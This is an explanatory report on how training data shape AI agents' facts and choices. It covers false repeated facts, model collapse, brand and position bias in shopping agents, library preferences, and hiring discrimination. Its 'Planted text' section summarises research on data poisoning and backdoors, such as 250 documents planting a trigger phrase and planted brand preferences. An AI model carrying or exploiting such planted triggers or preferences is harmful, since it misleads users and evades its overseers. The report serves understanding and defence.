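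When the errors were random, models with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59.0%. When all the errors followed one false rule, they gave it 48.8%, so they did not favour the truth. This may be because a model has to memorize random errors one by one but can learn a false rule as easily as a true one. But Krestnikov tried twice to confirm this explanation and failed, and the models did favour the truth over one other kind of rule-based error. The smaller models in the main experiment showed no preference for the truth even when the errors were random.

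If this result carries over to larger models and ordinary text, ten websites that each give a different wrong delivery time for a wholesaler may do little harm, while ten that copied the same wrong time could do a lot. An exploratory analysis in *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) is consistent with this. It found that models were less likely to classify a statement as false the more common it was, although the researchers estimated how common each statement was rather than counting occurrences in training data.

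Models can also make a false story more persuasive. According to the review *Generative AI and health misinformation*, models often add causes and scientific-sounding reasons to false health claims.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) studies a false story from real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. According to the posts, police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 of them with lighting fires on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, mixed with other text, and asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

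The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the false number, 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the 15.

In a further experiment, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Text with the correct number, 24, but the words "arrests for arson" led to false statements about arrests in 58.3% of answers. Text with the incorrect number, 183, but the correct legal wording led to no such statements.

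An agent also makes decisions with what it has learned, and its answer to a direct question about a fact is a poor guide to how it will use that fact. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" until the models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct comparisons. They then tested the models in a game where a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. The program picked the false capital in 2.7–21.3% of games, only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more than with models trained on the true capitals.

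Correcting a fact does not always correct the decisions that depend on it. Tian and Rizoiu trained one of the misled models further on the true capitals, until it preferred them in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the game, the program still picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from chance. The program was right 88.4% of the time when it used a model that had received the same extra training but had never seen the false statements.

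In that experiment, the false statements replaced the true ones. When the data contained both, as the web usually does, the program was right 82.7% of the time after the correction. The damage from ordinary false pages is therefore probably much closer to this milder case.

### Planted text

Data poisoning means adding text to a model's training data to change how the model behaves. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to influence.

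Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to make the models write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. This worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different planted behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested planted behaviour in agents and found that it appeared on at most 1.4% of prompts after post-training when planted text made up 0.01% of the data or less. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which studied later training rather than pretraining,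 found that the effect depended on the amount of clean data as well as the number of planted examples.

Planted text can also make a model repeat false facts without any special phrase in the prompt. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack that added medical misinformation to a widely used training dataset. False text amounting to 0.001% of the data increased harmful answers by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports that standard medical tests did not reveal which models had been trained on the false text.

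The team also built a checker that compares a model's answers with a database of medical relationships. In a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, although about one in five of its alarms was false. The checker is better suited to medicine, where such databases exist, than to the delivery terms of small suppliers.

For an agent that buys things, a planted preference may matter more than a planted fact. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on web text that included a small amount of material favouring one of two rival companies, such as Citroën and Renault. After pretraining, models of all sizes leaned towards the favoured company. Post-training on ordinary conversations weakened the effect, especially in larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect,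 while those with 709 million or more kept less than 15%. This is encouraging for commercial models, which are far larger, but the study tested no model above 1.3 billion weights.

Misleading pages that an agent finds during a search are a separate problem, because they do not change the model itself.

### Text written by other models

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that indiscriminate training on model-written text causes lasting damage to models, which researchers call model collapse. According to the summary of their result in *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events disappear from the models' output and their writing becomes less varied.

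Rare things can disappear by chance alone. Suppose that one in 1,000 mentions of glove suppliers in the training data refers to a small wholesaler, and that a model reproduces this share exactly. If it writes 1,000 new mentions, there is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that none of them names the wholesaler. If that happens and developers train the next model only on this text, neither that model nor later ones trained in the same way can learn that the wholesaler exists.

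This example assumes that model-written text completely replaces the original. Researchers broadly agree that collapse is inevitable in that case. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified statistical model, but argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes studies in which collapse was milder when researchers kept adding real data instead of replacing it.

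Researchers still disagree about whether real data prevent collapse or only postpone it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which errors stopped growing when real data accumulated, and another arguing that this only delays collapse, so that each round of training may need fresh real data. *Context Collapse* describes a finding that as little as 0.1% model-written text can stop a model from improving.

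Researchers disagree partly because they define "collapse" differently. Some use it for a decline that continues until the model is useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it for a model that does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model that stops improving but never gets worse has collapsed in the second sense but not in the first. Real data could therefore prevent the decline even if the model still stops improving.

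Researchers are also looking for remedies that need less real data. *ForTIFAI* (2025) changes the training procedure so that the model ignores words it predicts with high confidence, which are more likely to come from another model. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much model-written text before they collapsed. But as *SynthSentry* (2026) points out, most remedies require control of the training cycle, knowledge of which model wrote the text, or labels for the text. Developers who train on text from the open web usually have none of these.

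Developers also train models on model-written text on purpose. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 partly on data generated by other models, and at its launch the model came first on a broad index of tests. A model trained partly on such text can therefore still perform well on average. But losing information about one small wholesaler would hardly change an average, so the clinic can't tell from a high test score whether its agent still has information about local firms.

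### What developers can do about their data

Standard filters barely distinguish pages with planted text from other web pages, because they check form, language and quality but not whether claims are true. When Graf and colleagues simulated these filters, 5.5% of pages with planted text got through, compared with 7.2% of similar pages without it. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In the simulation, rewriting removed odd-looking strings but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's opinions.

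Developers can also give good sources more weight. The Pile, an open training dataset, includes three copies of Wikipedia as it stood in March 2020. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained only on the Pile had that same month as their effective cutoff for Wikipedia, whereas the newer copy in RedPajama, another dataset, had little visible effect. Repetition may explain the difference, but the comparison was not controlled, and the two datasets also contained different web crawls.

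Cheng and colleagues could trace these causes because they had access to the training data. Buyers of closed models learn much less. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic disclosed the knowledge cutoff and broad categories of data, such as public websites, proprietary data and the output of other models, but not, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the training data themselves or its methods. A clinic therefore can't find out whether the data included its wholesaler's website, or which year's version.

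A buyer can still test the model from outside. The method of Cheng and colleagues needs no training data, but it does need the probabilities the model gives to a text, which the buyer may be unable to see. Wang and colleagues used only the models' answers, and compared the library versions in them with public release dates. The clinic could do something similar by switching search off and asking about suppliers whose delivery terms changed on a known date. If the model gives the old terms, its knowledge of that supplier is out of date. If it gives the new ones, the capital game is a reason to check an actual order as well.

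## Why do agents favour well-known products and tools?

An agent can have correct, current facts about two glove suppliers and still choose one because its name appeared often in the training data. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) uses the term entity-perception bias for a model's tendency to favour particular brands and cultures over comparable alternatives.

This tendency comes from pretraining. Web pages about skin care mention a few brands again and again, often next to phrases such as "best overall" or "dermatologists recommend". Training on these pages makes a model more likely to produce those names when it recommends a moisturizer. Details in the prompt, such as a lower price, usually shift the probabilities more, so the name matters most when the options are otherwise equal, as with the clinic's two suppliers.

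### One real brand among ten

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three models lists of ten skin-care products. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names, such as PureGlow Essence. All ten had the same price, the same active ingredients, 4.5 stars and 5,000 reviews. The prompt described a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin and asked for one recommendation. A model that ignored names would pick the real brand about 10% of the time. The models picked it in all 670 valid trials, in English and Chinese. The same happened in a smaller test with USB cables and batteries, where the real brands were Anker and Duracell.

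Chu and Hou then put the real brand against a single invented rival and improved the rival's offer step by step. The rival won 4–6% of the time when the skin-care offers were equal and 64.3% of the time when its rating was 0.1 stars higher. Linear interpolation between these results suggests that the rival would win half the time with a lead of about 0.075 stars. A 7.3% discount or 1.6 times as many reviews would have the same effect.

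An unproven claim could also decide the choice. When the offers were equal, Chu and Hou added a made-up sentence about dermatologists and a peer-reviewed clinical trial to the rival's description. With that sentence, the rival won 73.3% of the time. It won 50.7% of the time with claims of popularity among skin-care enthusiasts, and only 10–13% with warnings of limited stock and other sales pressure.

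The three models differed a great deal:

| Model | Rival wins with 0.1 more stars | Rival wins with a clinical claim | Real brand wins when all nine rivals make the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 55% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 69% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 99% | 84.9% |

The threshold of 0.075 stars does not apply to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the rival at most about 42.5% of the time, however large the rival's lead in stars. Exaggerating the claim by adding a Stanford partnership and an award cut the rival's share from 55% to 8.8% with Claude but raised it to 92.5% with GPT-4o-mini.

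The last column of the table comes from a test with all ten products. When one rival made the clinical claim, the real brand's share dropped from 100% to 19.8% on average. When all nine made it, the share recovered to 93.8%, because the claim no longer distinguished the rivals and recommendations again depended on the brand name. Rivals that made no claim while others did received no recommendations in 1,414 trials.

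In a further experiment with 14,395 trials, Chu and Hou had the models rank ten products and varied the brand, the product details and the order of the list. Product details explained 82.4% of the variance in rank, position in the list 6.5% and brand 1.2%. These shares depend on how much the offers differ. In the 670 trials, every product had the same details, so details could not explain the results. The brand name mattered most when the details were middling, where the real brand had an average rank of 1.5 and the invented ones 5.6. With excellent details, real and invented brands both came first, and with poor details both came close to last.

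All three models now have successors, and two of them were small, cheap models even when Chu and Hou tested them. A more serious limit is that the rivals were invented, whereas most products in a real shop are mentioned somewhere on the web. A model might avoid a name it doesn't recognize without having any special preference for CeraVe. Chu and Hou reject this explanation because a strong bias against unknown names would take a large ratings lead to overcome. But a lead of 0.1 stars would also overcome a mild bias, so their result doesn't settle the question.

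### Unknown names and less famous ones

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, separated the two explanations with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They put five real product pages from the Italian market in the prompt and asked the models to rank them for a shopper's question. On one page, they changed only the names. The page had an average rank of 3.21 under its own brand and product name and 3.65 under invented names, which is 0.44 places worse. Little-known real brands ranked better than invented ones, but famous and little-known real brands differed by only 0.05 places, which could be chance.

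In this test, then, being unknown put a brand at a disadvantage, but being less famous did not. The effect was also much weaker than in Chu and Hou's trials, probably because the five pages described different products, so the models could base their choice on more than the brand.

Fame matters more when the model has to come up with the names itself. Monaco and colleagues also collected 19,200 answers to 80 questions, such as which motorbike insurance to choose. They measured each brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched for it on Google. Brands in the most popular fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Web search made almost no difference. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100 without web search, and in 0.89 more with it.

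One reason may be that models put familiar names in their search queries. Of the most popular travel brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned, 45% were in its first query, before it had seen any results, compared with 7% of the least popular. The figures for insurance brands were lower, at 8% and 1%.

These answers cannot show that the models were unfair, since popular brands may also be better or easier to buy. They may also understate the disadvantage of very small firms, because Monaco and colleagues counted only brands that at least one system had mentioned five times. A family wholesaler with only a few web pages would probably not have been counted.

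### Is it reasonable to trust a known name?

Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that established brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers. A name that a model does not recognize probably belongs to a new or small firm with a short record. That is a legitimate reason to prefer the known brand when everything else is equal. Even a slight reason can decide a tie, so choosing the real brand 670 times out of 670 is not irrational in itself.

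This defence does not fit how the models respond to marketing. A buyer who is wary of unknown firms should also be wary of their unproven claims, but Gemini 3 Flash chose the unknown brand 99% of the time once its description mentioned a clinical trial. Recognition is also a poor measure of reliability. A firm founded after the knowledge cutoff is unknown to the model however good its products are, and a family wholesaler may have supplied local clinics for forty years without anyone writing about it online.

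A preference for well-known brands also has different consequences when the same few models choose for millions of buyers. Human shoppers know different brands, and some like to try new ones. If most agents break ties in favour of the well-known brand, a new firm with an equally good offer will make few sales and collect few reviews, so the next models will have little text about it to learn from. Monaco and colleagues warn of this "rich-get-richer" effect, although they did not measure it over time.

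The agent's preference for the known supplier does the clinic no harm if the two offers really are equal, but it costs the clinic money if the agent never collected the details that would have shown how they differ.

### Why models recommend Brooks instead of Nike

Frequency in the training data does not fully explain which brands models choose. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories. In a separate conversation, he asked them to recommend one and then say which they would pick. The brand models picked most often differed from the one they named most often in 26 categories. For running shoes, models usually named Nike but picked Brooks. They also named Chrome but picked Firefox, and named Walmart but picked Aldi.

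Parikh looked for the origin of these picks in three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Pretraining had already linked some brands to advice. One pretrained model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. These picks therefore depend on the text around a name as well as how often the name occurs.

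The largest change came later, in a stage called direct preference optimization. In this stage, a model learns from pairs of answers, one of which developers have marked as better. This raised the probability of the recommended brand over the most commonly named one by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet these brands hardly appeared in the pairs. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs for one model and found only four answers in which the recommended brand came first. The stage also changed choices unrelated to brands. When that model was asked to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto rose from 27% before the stage to 67% after it.

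Parikh suspects that the preferences come from other models that developers use to judge which answer is better. One of the three models learned from GPT-4o's ratings, and that stage of training moved its picks 8 points towards brands that GPT-4o recommends. The evidence is limited because all three models came from one laboratory, and because for one of them the change in actual answers appeared only in a later stage. If Parikh is right, balancing web text about glove suppliers would not be enough to make an agent neutral, because post-training on unrelated subjects could still change which supplier it picks.

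### Position and labels in an online shop

Shopping agents also react to how a shop presents its products. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop with eight categories, including staplers and fitness watches. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. An agent looked at a screenshot and bought one product for a typical person. The researchers generated 500 pages for each category, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels.

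They gave each product *j* a score, *U*ⱼ, which adds up separate effects for its position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The probability that the agent buys it is

P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ)

where the sum covers all eight products. The constant absorbs whatever the model makes of the brand name and description, so the other effects are separate from brand preference. An effect of size β multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row had an effect of 1.224, which multiplies the odds by 3.4.

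These estimates imply that, if all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would buy the one in the second column of the top row 27% of the time and the one at the bottom right 4.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 would buy the one at the top left 37% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weaker preference and would buy the one in the third column of the top row 20% of the time.

Labels and ratings mattered too. This is how often each model would buy a product that it otherwise buys 10% of the time:

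| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| 0.1 more stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The models also missed offers that were plainly better. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15% of the time. Older models often missed a 1% discount, but failed much less often when the discount was 10%.

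The preference for certain positions probably does not come from product information in the training data, which could not teach a model that the second column holds better products. The three models favoured different columns, although developers train most models on much of the same public web. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. Misreading the screenshot is not the cause either, because position still mattered when the agents received a plain text list. Training text may contribute to the preference for the top row, since people often put the best item first in a list, but the experiments did not test this.

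Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Telling them to ignore position and prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but some preference for position remained. An agent can compare products on a criterion such as price, but it may have no similar way to notice and correct for the effect of their order.

Labels and marketing claims appear in the prompt, but the weight a model gives them comes from training. Web text often connects clinical trials, awards and high sales with good products, and people who rate answers may favour those that cite such evidence. Such evidence does sometimes indicate a good product, so an agent that ignored every endorsement would lose useful information.

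### When popularity points to the wrong product

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, used 200 shopping tasks in which one product met all of the buyer's conditions and the others each missed one. They then added a claim to one of the worse products, for example that it had sold more than 10,000 units in the last month. The share of correct choices fell from 86.5% to 62.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 89.5% to 71.0% for DeepSeek-R1.

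Marketing phrases such as "flash sale" lowered GPT-4o's score by 18 percentage points but had little effect on the other three models. Prestige also misled models in tasks other than shopping. When Gemini 3 Pro had to pick the best of several scientific papers, adding a famous affiliation to a weaker paper reduced its accuracy from 95% to 57%.

In a further test with GPT-4o and job applications, the claims worked only when the choice was close. When the weaker candidates missed two of three criteria instead of one, accuracy stayed at 98% or higher whatever the researchers added. This fits Chu and Hou's finding that brand names matter most when product details are middling.

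Sellers can try to exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues gave a second model the sales figures of all eight products and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent, and in one case by 23.6 points, but three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect. Monaco and colleagues found that rewriting raised a product by only 0.02 places in a ranking of five. Their rewrites followed general style advice and had to keep every fact unchanged, whereas the model in Allouah's study had information on the competing products and could adapt its text to them.

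### Languages, libraries and cloud services

Coding agents make similar choices when a user describes a program without saying how to build it. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, all now old, on 525 programming tasks in Python. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, and all relied heavily on NumPy, a library for numerical work. In up to 45% of the tasks where a model used NumPy, the reference solution did not use it. This is not always a mistake, since a task can have several good solutions, and the prompt told the models to use some library.

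The models favoured older libraries over newer ones. They used pandas, a 2010 library for handling tables, in 58% of the tasks. They never used Polars, a similar library from 2020 whose following on the code-sharing site GitHub was growing twice as fast. For web servers, they used Flask, from 2010, in 88% of their answers and FastAPI, from 2018, in 9%.

Twist and colleagues also asked models to write the initial code for five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model used Rust, a language designed for speed and safe use of memory.

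The models had the relevant knowledge. When Twist and colleagues asked which languages would suit these projects, the models did not rank Python highly. Their top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. Tian and Rizoiu's models showed a similar mismatch between their direct answers about capitals and the choices they supported in a game. A user who asks an agent for advice about languages therefore can't assume its code will follow that advice.

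Training data probably explain part of the preference for Python, since model developers take much of their training code from GitHub. But Python did not have the most contributors on GitHub until 2024, and an even sample of the site would contain a more balanced mix of languages. Twist and colleagues therefore suspect that developers deliberately included more Python or encouraged its use in post-training.

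Twist and colleagues cite earlier research in which models favoured particular providers of cloud services, which rent out computing power and storage. Parikh's survey also suggests such a preference, since cloud providers were one of 16 categories in which the brand that models picked most often was also the one they named most often.

### What agents add to real projects

Agents' choices look more varied when they work on existing software. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject) from five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, in four programming languages. The agents loaded libraries in 29.5% of the pull requests and used 3,988 different external libraries. In Python alone they used 948, compared with fewer than 40 per model in the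 earlier tests.

Much of the variety may reflect the projects rather than broader preferences in the models. The agents added a new library to a project's list of requirements in only 1.3% of pull requests. In most other cases they were probably using libraries that the maintainers had already chosen. When agents did add new libraries to Python projects, familiar names such as requests, NumPy and pandas were among the most common.

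An existing project guides a coding agent the way a purchasing policy guides the clinic's agent, by settling choices that would otherwise depend on training. An agent starting a new project has no such guide, and its early choices of language and library are hard to change later.

### Is a familiar tool the better choice?

There are good reasons to let agents use the tools they know. A model that has seen thousands of examples of a library may make fewer mistakes with it, and a slightly better library is not worth using if the agent calls functions that do not exist. A popular library is also more likely to have active maintainers and users who can help.

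*Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2025) measured how well six models handle 170 Python libraries. In one task, GPT-4o had to convert map data from one coordinate system to another. Its code scored 90 out of 100 when it had to use the library GDAL. With Shapely, a similarly popular library, its code scored 49 and failed to run because of a syntax error. A clinic's software supplier would have good reason to let the agent use GDAL.

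Zhang and colleagues compared 188 pairs of competing libraries on each model and found a considerable difference in quality in only 11.17% of the comparisons. Popularity was also a weak guide to quality. The more popular library of a pair scored higher 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 86% of the pairs, the better library depended on the model. The scores are approximate because another model judged whether the code was correct and nobody tested it by running it.

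These results are a reason to choose a tool that a particular model handles well, but little reason to choose the most popular one. To find out which library its model handles better, a team would have to try both. Code that scores well may still be unsuitable, since a trading platform written in flawless Python may be too slow. The model may also work best with an old version of a tool, and Wang and colleagues found that old versions often have known security flaws.

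Developers can close some of the gap without changing libraries. When Zhang and colleagues added a worked example using the required library to the prompt, the average difference between competing libraries shrank by up to 45%. But where two libraries had been about equal, an example sometimes put one ahead. A fair comparison therefore needs equally good examples for both.

### What weakens the preference

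Stating what the buyer wants weakens the preference for well-known brands, but not by much if the description is general. Monaco and colleagues added three sentences about the buyer's life, experience and attitude to price. For a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible, the advantage of a brand with ten times as many Google searches fell from 0.98 to 0.80 extra mentions per 100 answers. For a buyer with the same attitude to price but a different life stage or level of experience, it fell to 0.89, a drop that could be due to chance.

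Warnings can help too. Tang and colleagues told GPT-4o to guard against biases and judge products by their quality. False claims of high sales then lowered its accuracy by 8.5 percentage points instead of 19.5. They also trained two smaller models on 50 examples of sound hiring decisions. One model's accuracy rose from 68% to 76% when a chief executive recommended a weaker candidate. Its accuracy rose almost as much without the recommendation, so the training seems to have improved the model's choices in general more than its resistance to prestige.

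Comparable data help more, because they remove ties that the agent would otherwise break by choosing a well-known name. The clinic could require its agent to record the same details for every supplier, such as the price per box including delivery, the delivery date and the safety certificate, and to leave a field blank if it finds no evidence. The agent would then search further for a missing price instead of choosing by reputation. The clinic should also check any certificate or trial that affects the decision, since an invented one can influence the choice as much as a real advantage.

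If offers remain equal, the clinic can write its own rule, such as choosing the nearest supplier. It can also run the comparison several times, listing the suppliers in a different order each time. If the winner changes with the order, the agent's choice depends partly on position, and the clinic should apply its rule instead.

Hiding the suppliers' names is another option, but this also stops the agent from using real knowledge about their reliability. The agent may also still recognise some of them. When Monaco and colleagues removed all names from product pages and asked models to guess the brand, the models were right 38% of the time.

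None of this helps a supplier that the agent never considers. In a small test by Chu and Hou, a simple search tool gave the model only the five descriptions closest to the buyer's request. When no rival used marketing claims, CeraVe and the other real brand in the test were never among the five, so the model never recommended them. The clinic can keep a small wholesaler in the comparison by giving the agent a list of local suppliers that it must include.

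## Does an agent serve all people and places equally well?

When an agent prefers a famous skin-care brand, a new firm loses some sales. If the clinic also uses its agent to sort applications for a receptionist's job, a similar preference for some names over others could keep someone from getting an interview.

Training data can cause unequal treatment through stereotyped associations or through thin coverage. A model that learns to associate a group with some trait or job carries that association into its decisions. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2018 report on an Amazon recruiting tool that had learned to penalize résumés with the word "women's". Where coverage of a group, language or region is thin, the model gives worse answers even if it has learned no stereotype. More text about a region can improve coverage, but it won't remove a stereotype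 that the new text repeats.

### Countries and languages

Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, separated ignorance of a country from weakness in its languages. Native speakers wrote 100 questions about national statistics, such as the fertility rate, in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, and the team translated them into English. They then asked eight models the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. These are the average shares of correct answers in two of the five languages:

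| Language of the question | Nigeria | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.1% | 49.2% | 50.2% |
| Yorùbá | 11.2% | 27.5% | 26.6% |

In English, the models scored about 30 points lower on the Nigerian questions than on the British and American ones. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered their scores on the Nigerian questions by only 9 points, partly because those scores were already low. The three strongest models, which included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, scored 66–79% on the British and American questions in English, but no model scored above 31% on the Nigerian questions in any language.

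The amount of text about a country does not fully explain this, since far more web text deals with the United States than with the United Kingdom, and the models did equally well on both. The kind of fact also matters. In a further test on all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 96% of questions about culture and 98% about politics, but only 26% about statistics. Afolabi and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the cause is the format, because the figures are public but are in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. British and American figures also come from official tables, though news sites may repeat them more often.

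In the Nigerian result, 81 of the 100 answers come from one survey report, so it rests on fewer separate facts than it seems. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the models lack the facts, because letting them answer in English barely helped. But the models may have stored some of the facts and have trouble recalling them, as Calderon and colleagues found with facts from Wikipedia.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury et al., 2026) contains over 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries in 91 languages, many from school exams and professional licence tests. Some concern widely documented facts about a place, and others concern facts found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices. Four leading models scored an average of 14.5 points lower on the local facts. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, fell from 83.3% to 67.0%. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the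 largest shares of regional questions on which the tested models as a group did no better than guessing.

The four leading models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher on regional questions in the original language than in English, the opposite of the Yorùbá result. They may have learned local facts from local-language text, whereas Nigeria publishes its health surveys in English. Errors in the machine translations into English could also explain part of the difference.

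If a clinic in Lagos uses an agent to estimate demand for maternity supplies from the national fertility rate, its order is more likely to be wrong than a similar order from one in Leeds. Overall model rankings are only a rough guide for such a clinic. The model with the best average in INCLUDE-2.0 was not the best in 36 of the 91 languages, although the difference was statistically significant in only eight.

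### How a matched-pair test works

A matched-pair test gives a system two cases that differ in one feature, such as a name, and compares the outcomes. Suppose an agent screens 1,000 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair are identical, except that one has a name common among White Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. The results are:

| | Black name approved | Black name rejected |
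|---|---|---|
| White name approved | 520 pairs | 50 pairs |
| White name rejected | 30 pairs | 400 pairs |

The agent approves 570 of the 1,000 applications with White names and 550 of the 1,000 with Black names, so the approval rates are 57% and 55%. In 920 pairs, both applications get the same decision, so these pairs don't affect the gap. In the other 80, the agent approves only the application with the White name 50 times and only the one with the Black name 30 times, which produces a gap of (50 − 30)/1,000, or 2 percentage points.

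To judge whether the gap is due to chance, we also need only those 80 pairs. If neither group had an advantage, each of them would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test compares the two counts, *b* and *c*:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*) = 19²/80 = 4.51

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so this gap is probably real. If the counts were 210 and 190 instead of 50 and 30, the gap would still be 2 points, but χ² would be 19²/400, or 0.90, which could easily be chance.

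The agent with 400 split decisions may still be worse for applicants, because it gave different answers to two identical applications in 40% of pairs. Some of this may be random variation in the model's output. The clinic can check by submitting each application twice and counting how often the answer changes.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran this test with 24,024 pairs on each of 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved only the White name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. If the same proportion of the clinic's pairs had only one name approved, it would need roughly 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. If it has forty applications, it can reuse each with many names, but the result will apply only to similar applications.

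### Which applicants do models favour?

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model in the study that favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results could be chance given how many models Gao and colleagues tested. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from 2026, showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points.

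Gao and colleagues suspect that pretraining data led the earliest model to favour White applicants, and that developers then overcorrected in post-training. This is plausible, but the study included only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any of the models were trained.

Human employers also discriminate. In a field experiment, researchers sent more than 83,000 made-up applications to large US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, or by 1.6 points when adjusted for employer and occupation. In an earlier experiment in Boston and Chicago, the gap was 3.2 points. That gap was large because only about 6.5% of applications got a call, and White names received 50% more calls than Black names. If a model approves more than half of applications, the same 3.2-point gap changes an applicant's chances by only about 6%.

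The direction of the gap can also depend on the decision. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o-mini, on estimating salaries for 2,484 résumés. On average, all five gave the male versions salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher than the female versions. Besides the name, title and pronouns, the versions differed in wording, with words such as "decisive" in the male ones and "empathetic" in the female ones. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap. An agent could therefore invite slightly more women to interviews and still propose lower pay for them.

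In Singapore, models favoured members of the ethnic majority. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on résumés that had no names and indicated ethnicity and gender only through languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Résumés with markers of Chinese or Caucasian men generally did best, and those with markers of Malay or Indian women tended to do worst. When the models scored each résumé separately, the most successful group reached the top score in a larger share of jobs than the least successful group, by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Some activities, such as a robotics club, may have suggested useful skills. But in a further test of four models, where only the stated languages differed, the version indicating a Chinese candidate still won most often in every model.

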